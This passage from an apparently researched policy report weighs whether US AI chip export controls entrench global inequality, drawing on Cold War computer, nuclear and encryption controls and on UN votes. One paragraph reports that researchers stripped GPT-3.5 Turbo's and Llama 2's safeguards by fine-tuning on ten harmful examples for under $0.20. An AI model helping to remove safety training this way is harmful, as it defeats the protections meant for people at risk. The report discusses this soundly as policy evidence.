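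AI companies' own rules limit access in fewer countries. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, Russia or Iran, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. In China this was largely the companies' choice, since ordinary use of their models needed no US export licence. Both companies offer their models in most African countries, so these restrictions explain little of the low use there.

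### How much do export controls add?

None of these studies isolates the effect of export controls on research or investment in third countries. The evidence on timing and scale still supports a rough judgement for different groups:

| Countries | Main limits on computing power | Likely effect of US chip controls so far |
|---|---|---|
| China | Controls, less revenue | Large |
| Gulf states | Controls, since money and energy are plentiful | Delays of months or more |
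| Germany, Japan and other close allies | Fewer giant technology companies, slower construction | Close to none |
| Malaysia, Brazil and others newly needing licences | Money, electricity, chip supply | Small until November 2026, unclear since |
| Most low-income countries | Money, electricity, skills | Very small |
| Low-income countries under a US arms embargo | The same, often with war | Severe in law, hard to see in practice |

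The clearest sign that the controls have affected China is the quality of its chips. SunMedia reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, which makes the average chip there about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. If the chips were equally powerful, China's share of computing power would be about 18 per cent. This eight-point gap could overstate the effect of the controls, because the Chinese government has also encouraged companies to buy domestic chips, or understate it, because the controls also limit how many chips China can get.

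Chinese factories can't easily make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says that US controls limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up.

Lifting the controls on China would narrow the gap between the two leading countries without giving Ghana any more chips. During a shortage, it might leave fewer chips for everyone else, because Chinese companies would bid for the same supply. Most of the chips that China can't buy probably go to large American companies, though some may go to third countries.

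Most low-income countries buy too few chips for controls aimed at large clusters to matter much. The Cape Town grant would buy at most 140 H100s, while the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer have about 1,700 a year without a licence. The very large clusters that Epoch AI listed in 2025 as planned outside the United States were in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India. India's is the most relevant to the equity argument, because it shows that a poor country with large companies could run into a limit that most poor countries would never reach. Reliance Industries planned a one-gigawatt data centre there, which Epoch estimated could hold about 450,000 Blackwell chips, some 20 times the ordinary cap for the whole country under the 2025 rule.

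The important exception is the arms embargo group, whose members can't expect a licence for even one H100. The group includes about a third of the countries that the World Bank classes as low-income, among them Afghanistan, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. War and poverty probably keep out far more chips than this rule does. But if a university in Kinshasa won a grant like Cape Town's, it might be unable to buy the same chips, even though there is little reason to think that 140 chips there would threaten anyone.

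The controls may even have increased investment in some third countries. Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia, giving data-centre builders there customers they might not otherwise have had. This would appear as a gain in a count of chips in Malaysia, although Malaysian researchers may not have been able to use them.

Comparing neighbouring countries could give a better estimate of how the licence requirement affects investment. Vietnam has needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, while Thailand did not until November 2026, so researchers could compare how investment in the two changed after 2023. They would have to account for the Chinese demand that the controls diverted to Thailand, or they would overestimate how much the requirement reduced investment in Vietnam.

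## What did earlier technology controls do to the countries they excluded?

US controls on AI chips are only four years old, so evidence about the effects of long exclusion has to come from earlier controls on computers, nuclear technology and encryption. Those controls held countries back most when the technology depended on equipment that few suppliers could make, and least when anyone could copy it. Large countries could often find substitutes or negotiate exceptions, which was much harder for small, poor ones.

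### Computers for the Soviet Union and China

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran an embargo on communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members, eventually 17, included Japan and most of NATO. They agreed on lists of goods to withhold, such as advanced machine tools, telecommunications equipment and, from 1958, computers.

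The Soviet Union built its own computers and stole much of what it couldn't make. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were assigned to steal foreign technology. Some Western companies also sold technology to the Soviets. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied milling machines that helped a Leningrad shipyard make submarine propellers too quiet for NATO to track.

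American estimates of the remaining lead varied widely. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. The department later estimated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, and that Soviet acquisitions had cut it to four to six years by the mid-1980s.

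Soviet chipmaking was far behind the West's when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *High-Performance Computing* (1994), Goodman, Levin and colleagues, a group of American and Russian specialists, found that Russian factories still couldn't reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors. Western factories were putting more than a million transistors on a chip, and Intel had sold one with about 30,000 in 1978.

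It is hard to say how much of this gap CoCom caused. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy was probably the most important cause, because it couldn't make wide use of foreign technology even after obtaining it. According to a summary from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, even studies designed to measure the effect of export controls found no substantial evidence that it was significant. But Cappiello (2010), in a master's thesis on the 1960s, argues that policies on both sides widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. The effects of Western controls and Soviet economic problems are also hard to separate. Soviet planners chose to copy American chips, and the industry moved so fast that a copy was out of date by the time it was ready.

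The embargo also changed what Soviet engineers worked on. They linked many slow processors together and developed more efficient algorithms, and the Russian members of Goodman's group considered this very successful for high-priority work. Other scientists had very little remote access to large computers. A government that is short of computers will probably give them to its weapons designers first, so an embargo meant to weaken an army may harm civilian research more.

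China was much poorer than the Soviet Union but at times faced stricter rules. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) describes how the United States argued in 1968 that no computer on CoCom's list should go there. The next year, to hinder Chinese nuclear tests, CoCom made 42 kinds of goods harder to export to China than to the Soviet Union. But Japan and several European countries wanted to sell to China, and President Nixon wanted better relations. By March 1975, members had removed the extra restrictions on everything except computers, and they could approve individual computer sales for civilian use. China's huge market and diplomatic importance helped it get easier terms, and a small country had neither advantage.

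### India's supercomputers

India completed one of two proposed purchases of supercomputers from the United States. A popular account leaves this out and holds that the United States refused to sell India a supercomputer, so India built its own.

India first asked for a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer with two processors. In a letter published by the National Security Archive (1987), President Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the United States would agree to sell India a supercomputer with suitable safeguards. In October 1987 the two governments settled on the single-processor X-MP/14, for monsoon research. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, India was the first developing country that Washington cleared to buy this model. In a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, the Indian government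 confirmed that the United States would not release the larger model, and said that the smaller one used identical processors and met India's needs (*Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987).

The machine came with strict conditions. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that the building needed high fences and armed guards, and that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room. The United States also barred the use of the machine for nuclear and space research.

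The second purchase failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore around 1990 (Auerbach 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*). American officials spent two years arguing about how to keep India from using it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up in December 1992. By then the computer was so outdated that Cray couldn't find another buyer.

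By then India had its own supercomputer, the PARAM. The government had set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988, with 375 million rupees for three years, or about $12 million at mid-1990s exchange rates. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, says delays in getting the first Cray were a major motive. The failed second purchase can't have been one, because the programme was already running.

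C-DAC imported the chips and developed everything else. It connected 256 transputers, small British processors designed to work in groups. Goodman and colleagues thought ordinary processors like these were hard to control because factories made them in large numbers, dealers sold them outside the CoCom countries, and hundreds could fit in a suitcase.

The first full PARAM, delivered in August 1991, had a theoretical peak of a billion calculations per second, about five times that of the X-MP/14. But it ran real programs at only 100 to 200 million calculations per second, so the two machines were probably similar in speed for everyday scientific work. Auerbach reports that a later PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, but that figure is probably also based on theoretical peaks. The PARAM's clearest advantage was its price of $350,000.

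The PARAM was also harder to use than the Cray. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) quotes an engineer who had helped move a weather forecasting program from the Cray to a PARAM and found the results inexact and the performance unstable. He had since gone to work for Cray's owner. The head of C-DAC replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that the PARAM had still met its targets.

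The PARAM seems to have had a limited market. C-DAC had sold 24 machines by October 1993, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), but only 30 by October 1996. That year, India's main nuclear research centre was planning to buy a Cray, although it had built its own supercomputers. C-DAC's PARAM 10000 reached 100 billion calculations per second in 1998, when American machines were about ten times as fast, according to Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998). Two decades later, according to StorageNewsletter, India's largest supercomputing resource was a pair of Crays. One was at the weather centre that had received the X-MP/14.

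The restrictions spurred India to build an industry, but that industry did not replace American suppliers. The restrictions also delayed some research. According to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998), the institute in Bangalore received an American supercomputer in 1996, about six years after Cray finished the machine it never delivered.

The security benefit is doubtful. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and a US study described in the Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers* found that nuclear weapons work needed less computing power than the United States could control. Gary Milhollin, the project's director, had argued in 1993 that the PARAM showed the refusal was right, because a person's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell them an assault rifle. That is a fair argument for withholding much better machines, but the United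 States could attach conditions to the sale of a Cray, while India was free to use a PARAM for weapons research or sell it to anyone.

India's PARAM supercomputer took more than 300 person-years of work. India was poor, but it had hundreds of skilled engineers and a government willing to pay them. Few countries with a similar income per person could have built one.

### Nuclear technology

Controls on nuclear technology are part of a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five countries may have nuclear weapons, and all other members promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members also promise to support the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, with consideration for the needs of developing countries.

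This promise is hard to keep safely, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear exports. The group added a list of dual-use goods in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

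Many developing countries complain that the treaty promised them exchange, but a group most of them don't belong to decides what they can buy. Similar complaints about peaceful uses continue at the United Nations.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's treatment of India strengthens the complaint. India never joined the treaty, and after 1974 it lost most of its foreign nuclear suppliers. It kept building reactors but had only about 2,700 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, against a target of 10,000. In 2008, after American lobbying, the group exempted India from its usual conditions. This gave a large country that had built bombs outside the treaty access to trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get.

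The best defense of earlier technology controls is that few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) credits export controls with helping to make disasters involving weapons of mass destruction rare, and recommends similar controls on AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also uses the nuclear rules as a model for limiting access to computing power.

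Export controls were only one of the reasons nuclear weapons did not spread further. American security guarantees gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb, and inspections made secret programmes riskier. The controls also failed to stop some transfers. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

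For most poor countries, cost was a bigger obstacle to nuclear power than the suppliers' rules. A large reactor costs billions of dollars and needs a strong electricity grid. South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station. Many others get help from the International Atomic Energy Agency with other uses of nuclear technology, such as cancer treatment and crop breeding, which don't need an enrichment plant.

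### Encryption and satellite navigation

In the 1990s, US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. American companies could generally sell browsers abroad only with 40-bit keys, while customers at home could have 128-bit ones. The number of possible 40-bit keys is:

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

A computer can find a 40-bit encryption key, the length US rules allowed in exported browsers in the mid-1990s, by trying every possible key. In 1995 a French researcher did this in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key was far too long to find this way.

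Foreigners soon had other sources of strong encryption. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an email encryption program, and copies quickly spread abroad. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which were legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. In South Africa, a start-up called Thawte set out to make a secure web server free of the American restrictions. It then moved into certifying websites, and an American competitor agreed to buy it for $575 million in 1999.

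The United States dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. *Sovereign by necessity* attributes their failure to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. Foreign users faced a short delay, and a middle-income country could produce a successful competitor because the work needed good programmers and ordinary computers. But in 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick some browsers and websites, including some US government sites, into using the weak keys left over from the restrictions.

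Satellite navigation shows that a country may build a substitute even if nobody has cut it off. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis afterwards. *Sovereign by necessity* argues that this possibility led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Galileo is the best evidence, because Europe had been allied with the United States for decades, while Russia and China had obvious military reasons to want their own systems.

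### How far do these cases apply to AI?

AI chips are like nuclear equipment in that few companies can make them and large projects need many of them. But chips become outdated within years, while enriched uranium stays dangerous for centuries. AI chips also have many more everyday uses, so a buyer who is denied them loses more.

India's way around the computer controls would be harder to repeat today. C-DAC could freely import its processors, but US rules now cover AI chips, and the performance density test makes it harder to build a powerful system from many small chips. China can still link large numbers of its own weaker chips, as Soviet designers did, but a country with no chip industry can't. Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to work less well against China than against the Soviet Union, because Chinese companies are good at using and improving the technology they get.

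Smaller countries regained access to computers partly because the United States relaxed its controls as technology improved. A 1995 Stanford study, summarised by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that controlling computers below a certain speed would cost too much. The United States raised its limits the next year. The main threshold for AI chips has no scheduled increase, so countries excluded now could wait longer for access.

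Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but the largest open models need expensive chips to run, while encryption ran on any personal computer.

The older controls on goods had no equivalent of the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models. CoCom could block the sale of a computer but couldn't disable one already delivered. The guarded Cray in Delhi came closer, since Americans controlled the room it was in, and GPS came closer still, since the United States could degrade the signal. Europe's Galileo system began its first services in 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped doing so. Such a delay is bearable in navigation, because GPS kept working in the meantime and an older satellite signal is still useful. An AI model that arrived sixteen years late would be of little use against current cyberattacks.

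Poorer countries benefited from Galileo without paying for it, because anyone with a suitable receiver can use its open signal. Open-weight models can help them in the same way, as long as a developer elsewhere keeps paying to train new ones and its government lets it publish them.

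## Does classifying AI as sensitive entrench global inequality?

A control can prolong an inequality it did not cause. Most poor countries lacked chips and reliable electricity long before the United States restricted exports of AI technology, but a licensing rule could still keep them from catching up. Critics make five main arguments that controls prolong inequality. Each argument has a serious reply, but the strength of the reply depends on the country.

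### Late starters can't buy what the leaders bought

1. The countries that lead in AI built their industries while they could buy any chips they could afford.
2. Export controls now refuse or ration such chips to countries that start later.
3. A country without the chips can't train large models of its own, and its engineers can't learn by doing so.
4. It therefore remains a customer of the countries that started first.

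The economist Ha-Joon Chang made a similar argument about trade policy in 2002. He pointed out that Britain and the United States had protected their young industries with tariffs and later urged poorer countries to do without them.

*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop about the chip industry, argues that restrictions on AI entrench global inequality. Participants thought that high capital costs and export restrictions together shut out smaller nations and the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America (the Global South). Countries that can neither buy nor make chips would become "consumers of black-boxed technologies", or products they can't inspect. Gupta and Reddie use a stronger phrase, "enforced technological underdevelopment", and argue that compute thresholds are themselves a barrier to local innovation. The claim about thresholds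 is weak, because a threshold exempts everyone below it. For example, a Kenyan start-up training a small Swahili model would fall far below a threshold of 10^25 operations.

Few late starters are near the limits on chips either. The University of Cape Town's grant could buy at most 140 H100s, and no US chip rule in force has prevented such a purchase in South Africa. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips could repeat the training run of OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, in about nine weeks. That run took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Removing export restrictions alone would not let Cape Town buy more chips, although the workshop participants treated those restrictions and capital costs as one problem.

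The price of a given level of AI capability also falls quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024. The price halved about every three months.

Vinicius Santana Gomes, the Brazilian official who wrote that paper, raises this objection and answers it well. Prices fell most for using finished models, while the computing power needed for the most advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. A ministry that rents a cheap foreign model does not gain the ability to train one for its own language and laws, and it has to send its data abroad.

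The argument that classifying AI as sensitive entrenches global inequality does not hold for countries that want to use AI or train modest models, because they can usually do both. It is stronger for countries that want to compete with the leaders, because a modest model like GPT-3 no longer has any commercial value, but only a few developing countries have companies rich enough to try.

### Suppliers can use the threat of a cut-off

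1. Much of the world's AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models.
2. The government with power over those suppliers can cut off a foreign customer, and can often see what the customer is doing.
3. A country that fears losing access will avoid offending that government, even on matters unrelated to the dangers of AI.
4. Classifying AI as sensitive gives the government a legal way to cut off supply, and so gives it influence over other countries' policies.

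In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general mechanism, which they called weaponised interdependence. One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. A state that controls such a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

Ereli applies the idea to computing power. He estimates that Nvidia has 88 per cent of the market for the kind of AI chip it makes, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. The November 2026 chip rule shows both effects, since licences let officials stop a delivery and reporting conditions let them see who uses the chips. Ereli thinks that countries buying large amounts of computing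 power give "policy alignment as well as cash" in return.

A cutoff takes effect more slowly for chips than for hosted models. Chips that a country has already bought keep working, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a company has to keep buying new generations to stay competitive at the frontier. Access to a hosted model can end the same day, as it did for Anthropic's two models in June 2026. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites that episode as evidence that the United States can withhold access whenever it likes.

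A defender of controls can reply that the power to stop deliveries makes many sales possible, because a supplier without it would probably sell much less to countries it did not fully trust. The same power can also help make AI safer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries would have access to the best chips only if they regulated frontier AI.

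Such a bargain might be easier to enforce than the nuclear one because many steps in making AI chips have only one supplier, while each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The proposal acknowledges that large importers without such regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent limits on their supply.

The reply is convincing for conditions that reduce the danger, such as the UAE's promise to prevent diversion, but not for purely commercial ones. A treaty with published conditions would also leave less room for demands unrelated to safety than private deals do.

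Threatening to cut off access too often also weakens the threat. The Stimson Center expects countries that fear a cut-off to turn to other suppliers, probably Chinese ones. That would only partly solve their problem, because China's draft rules would let Beijing stop some supplies too. The rules would not let it stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded.

### Attackers get strong tools while defenders wait

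1. Determined attackers obtain strong AI tools despite restrictions, by getting round safeguards, stealing access or using models from elsewhere.
2. Defenders who obey the law have to wait until a company or government accepts them, and those accepted early are mostly in rich countries.
3. Attacks do the most damage while attackers have a tool and defenders do not.
4. Restriction therefore leaves poorer countries less secure compared with richer ones.

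The Stimson Center makes most of this case, although it writes mainly about the United States. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. In June 2026 it concluded that an open model with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos would be widely available within a year. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but thinks restriction draws money and attention away from fixing vulnerable software.

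Even a short delay in the spread of advanced AI may most help the countries with the weakest defences. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that advanced AI could harm these countries disproportionately because many have weak state institutions and recurring wars. They cite the internet in Myanmar as a technology that spread too fast, with access rising from less than 1 per cent of people in 2011 to about 44 per cent by 2020. It gave people information and new ways to earn a living, but some used the new platforms to spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence. The paper is about AI's dangers rather than export controls, but it gives poorer countries a reason to want some AI abilities to spread slowly.

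Whether restricting a model leaves other countries more exposed to hacking depends on when attackers get a similar one. Suppose a company gives a new model only to selected partners in January. Until attackers have something similar, the delay helps everyone, because the partners can repair widely used software. If a criminal group steals access in March, a tax office in Zambia is worse off than if it had also been a partner. Once an equally good open model appears in September, both the tax office and the criminals can download it.

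The argument is therefore about the months between March and September and applies mainly to software that no partner would examine. Nobody has measured how often attackers get such a head start.

Access alone would not protect the tax office either. Mythos finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, according to the Stimson Center. In November 2026 a Microsoft executive told the UN Security Council that attackers typically have a working attack within 24 hours after a weakness is discovered, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). An office with two technicians might learn of hundreds of flaws and fix only a few in time.

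### Those who hold the technology write the rules

1. People subject to a rule should be able to learn what it requires, influence it and challenge mistakes.
2. The countries that make advanced chips and models write the criteria for restricting them, and some of the criteria are secret.
3. The countries that lose access have little say and no effective appeal.
4. The rules are therefore unfair even when a particular decision is sensible, and they tend to overlook dangers that their authors don't face.

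Several critics make parts of this argument. Gupta and Reddie object that institutions in rich countries define security in terms of the most advanced models and threats to human survival. People in the Global South more often face automated policing, biometric systems that wrongly exclude them from services, and imported software that helps governments suppress dissent, none of which a compute threshold addresses. The Tech Global Institute told the UN that the priorities of rich countries still dominate debates on AI governance, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*.

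Secrecy makes the problem worse. According to News Times' *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an essay on the June order, officials presented their evidence to Anthropic only orally, so a customer in Lagos could not have seen it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* predicted in 2025 that developers would stop releasing their most advanced systems publicly and that other governments, including US allies, would know steadily less about them. This partly happened in 2026, although Britain's AI Security Institute has kept unusually deep access.

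A company that fails to get a US licence can ask a senior Commerce Department official to reconsider, so the claim that nobody can appeal is slightly too strong. But Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control act from the usual form of court review, so companies can bring only narrower claims in court, such as that an official exceeded their legal authority. Malaysia can comment on the November 2026 rule but has no procedure for contesting its place on the list of five countries.

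Defenders of controls can answer that no state owes others its most dangerous technology. Giving every affected country a vote would also give one to the governments that the controls are meant to stop, and they could use it to block controls, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement. GovAI's *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper about giving other countries a greater role, accepts that the leading AI states have real security concerns.

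Supporters of these controls can also argue that unequal treatment is fair when the risk is unequal. If chips disappear more often in one country than in another, it makes sense to check sales there more carefully. But it is hard to show where chips disappear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls assume someone can verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but the controls provide neither ability. A buyer's location can also be a poor guide to the risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a smuggling network that included a company in Texas and used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities had broken up the network by December 2025.

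The defence justifies refusing other countries a veto but not an explanation, since the United States could tell Brazil why it is on the list without showing smugglers how to avoid inspectors.

### Restriction pushes people towards worse-governed systems

1. People who lose access to a well-supervised AI system still want to use AI.
2. They can turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips, foreign cloud services or models that they run themselves.
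3. Authorities find it harder to see what happens on many of these systems, and users can more easily remove the safeguards.
4. Restriction without a supervised alternative may therefore move the danger elsewhere instead of reducing it, and leave poorer countries with the less safe systems.

Santana Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* mainly argues that classifying AI as sensitive entrenches global inequality. It says the effect would be smaller if governments offered an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service.

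His best evidence is that safeguards are easy to undo. Researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20 by training it further on ten harmful examples. They did the same to an open model, Llama 2. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, so restricting open weights would leave part of the problem in place. OpenAI could at least detect and block a customer who did this, but nobody can do that with a model on someone's own computer.

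The evidence that restriction drives people away is weaker. The paper cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 heads of cybersecurity, in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This shows that people get round an employer's ban when a better tool is easily available, but a hospital that can't get a licence for a server is in a very different position.

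The strongest objection is that most users in poorer countries chose open models for reasons other than export controls. The Stimson Center, which opposes restriction, says closed models are often more expensive and harder to adapt to local needs. Since people in most developing countries could also use the public versions of American models, their preference for Chinese open models reflects price more than export controls.

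The claim that the alternatives are worse governed is also debatable. A clinic in Peru that runs an open model on its own server keeps its patients' records in the building, under Peruvian law. For the patients, that may be better supervision, even though the model's developer can't see how the clinic uses it. The claim is most persuasive for the rare user who wants help with something dangerous, but such a user would look for a model without safeguards even if nobody had restricted the others.

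### How developing countries have voted

*Bridging the Gap between the North and South* (Qiao-Franco and Javadi, 2024) traces the diplomatic dispute to military inequality. It argues that developed countries bring civilian AI research into their armed forces while limiting others' access in order to keep their advantage. Many Global South countries can't match this, so they call for outright bans on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Freer trade in AI and a ban on AI weapons would both reduce the advantage of the strongest armies, so it is consistent to want both. Many supporters of a ban also have humanitarian reasons, which the paper's explanation leaves out.

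China has taken the complaint about access to the UN in a series of resolutions. In 2021 it proposed a text on the peaceful use of science and technology, which got 75 votes in the disarmament committee, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*. The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Because abstentions don't count against a resolution, it passed even though fewer than half of the countries that took part voted for it.

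The UN General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses of science and technology urged countries to promote cooperation without weakening their duty to prevent the spread of weapons, according to a 2022 United Nations report. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) says the resolution should protect every member's right to use them peacefully. Western governments have objected mainly that the resolution could undermine export control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement.

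The Assembly passed a second version in 2022 and a third on 2 December 2024, which refers to the Assembly's earlier resolutions and to the nuclear treaty. The revised 2024 draft listed 28 sponsors, half of them African, including Nigeria, Rwanda and Cameroon. About ten of the sponsors, such as Cuba, Syria and Zimbabwe, were under US arms embargoes at the time and had a direct interest in looser controls. India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia did not sponsor the draft. Sponsoring a draft is a stronger commitment than voting for it, so this doesn't show that these countries opposed the text, but the larger developing economies were less eager to put their names to it.

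A fourth version passed the committee on 31 October 2026, Beijing time. It asks countries to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement carried by CCTV News. This wording commits countries to little, because the United States does not accept that its chip controls conflict with any obligation. China had proposed its own restrictions on exporting AI models two weeks earlier.

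The full General Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December, Beijing time. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the state news agency Xinhua, said that AI was widening the technology gap between North and South, and criticised what he called a technological iron curtain. He said the resolution had again passed with a high number of votes but did not give the count. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so it does not require any government to change its licence decisions.

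Developing countries also disagree about who should lead on AI. In November 2026 another UN committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in governing civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes reports that Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making AI and setting the rules for it. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the work the Assembly had already assigned to a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Paraguay voted against. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to take part properly in the next dialogue.

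Zambia's reason is that a place in the discussion is of limited use to a government that can't pay for an expert or the flight.

Larger groups of countries have taken broader positions. The G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, declared in Havana in 2023 that states that dominate information technology should not use it to hold back other countries' development. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the UN and fairer access to the technology. African governments that met in Kigali in April 2025 focused more on funding and backed a proposed $60 billion AI fund.

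In the UN General Assembly's debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations mentioned AI, compared with five in the debate four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change. In closing, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that governance of AI must take account of developing countries and prevent a new divide.

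### Which arguments hold for which countries?

| Argument | Middle-income hosts of data centres | Poorest countries | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late starters can't buy what the leaders bought | Partly, for large projects | Rarely, except under an arms embargo | Yes, by design |
| Suppliers can use the threat of a cut-off | Yes | Little for chips, more for models | Yes, but China can retaliate |
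| Attackers get tools while defenders wait | Partly | Yes, for local systems that someone can repair | Hardly, since it has strong models of its own |
| Others write the rules | Yes | Yes, with smaller effects so far | Partly, since it also writes rules for others |
| Restriction leads to worse-governed systems | Possible, with little evidence | Possible, but price matters more | Yes for smuggled chips, less clearly for models |

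Controls affect countries in the middle of the ranking more than those at the bottom. Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have enough money and electricity to host large data centres, so a missing licence can be what stops a project. They also have a lot to lose if they displease the US government. The controls mainly hurt local companies rather than people who use AI, and the harm could last a long time if American companies take the customers and the best sites in the meantime.

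Thailand and Indonesia could reasonably accept some of this loss in return for slower progress by hostile armies or criminals. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the licences reduce smuggling, and nobody has yet published evidence on that for the November rule.

The poorest countries can rarely afford or power a large cluster, so for them the arguments about rules and access to hosted models are stronger than the one about chips. A sudden cut-off of a hosted model could have immediate effects if, for example, a small health service has built its records or translation around it and has no engineers to replace it. The chip argument holds for poor countries under a US arms embargo, and it could become relevant to others as they grow if the thresholds stay the same.

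The United States openly intends its controls on China to preserve its own lead, so the dispute is about whether holding China back is justified. *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army, and that excluding them also prevents an international agreement on AI safety. The first claim is hard to check from outside, and a civilian model can later serve an army. The essay itself contains evidence against the strongest version of the second claim. In February 2025, more than two years after the first chip controls, its author attended a closed meeting in Paris where China presented a new network of AI safety organisations.

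Unlike Malaysia and Malawi, China can also retaliate against US controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, as it had done by May 2025. The essay predicts that other countries will have to rebuild those supply chains at great cost. A poor country that buys neither advanced chips nor frontier models could therefore still pay more for motors and electronics that depend on those minerals.

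## What can countries without frontier developers do?

A country that can't count on foreign chips or models can run existing models on its own machines, adapt them to its languages, share computing power with its neighbours, or negotiate for more reliable access. According to CNAS, 67 countries had at least one government-backed project to reduce their dependence on foreign AI by mid-2026, though two-fifths of them had only one.

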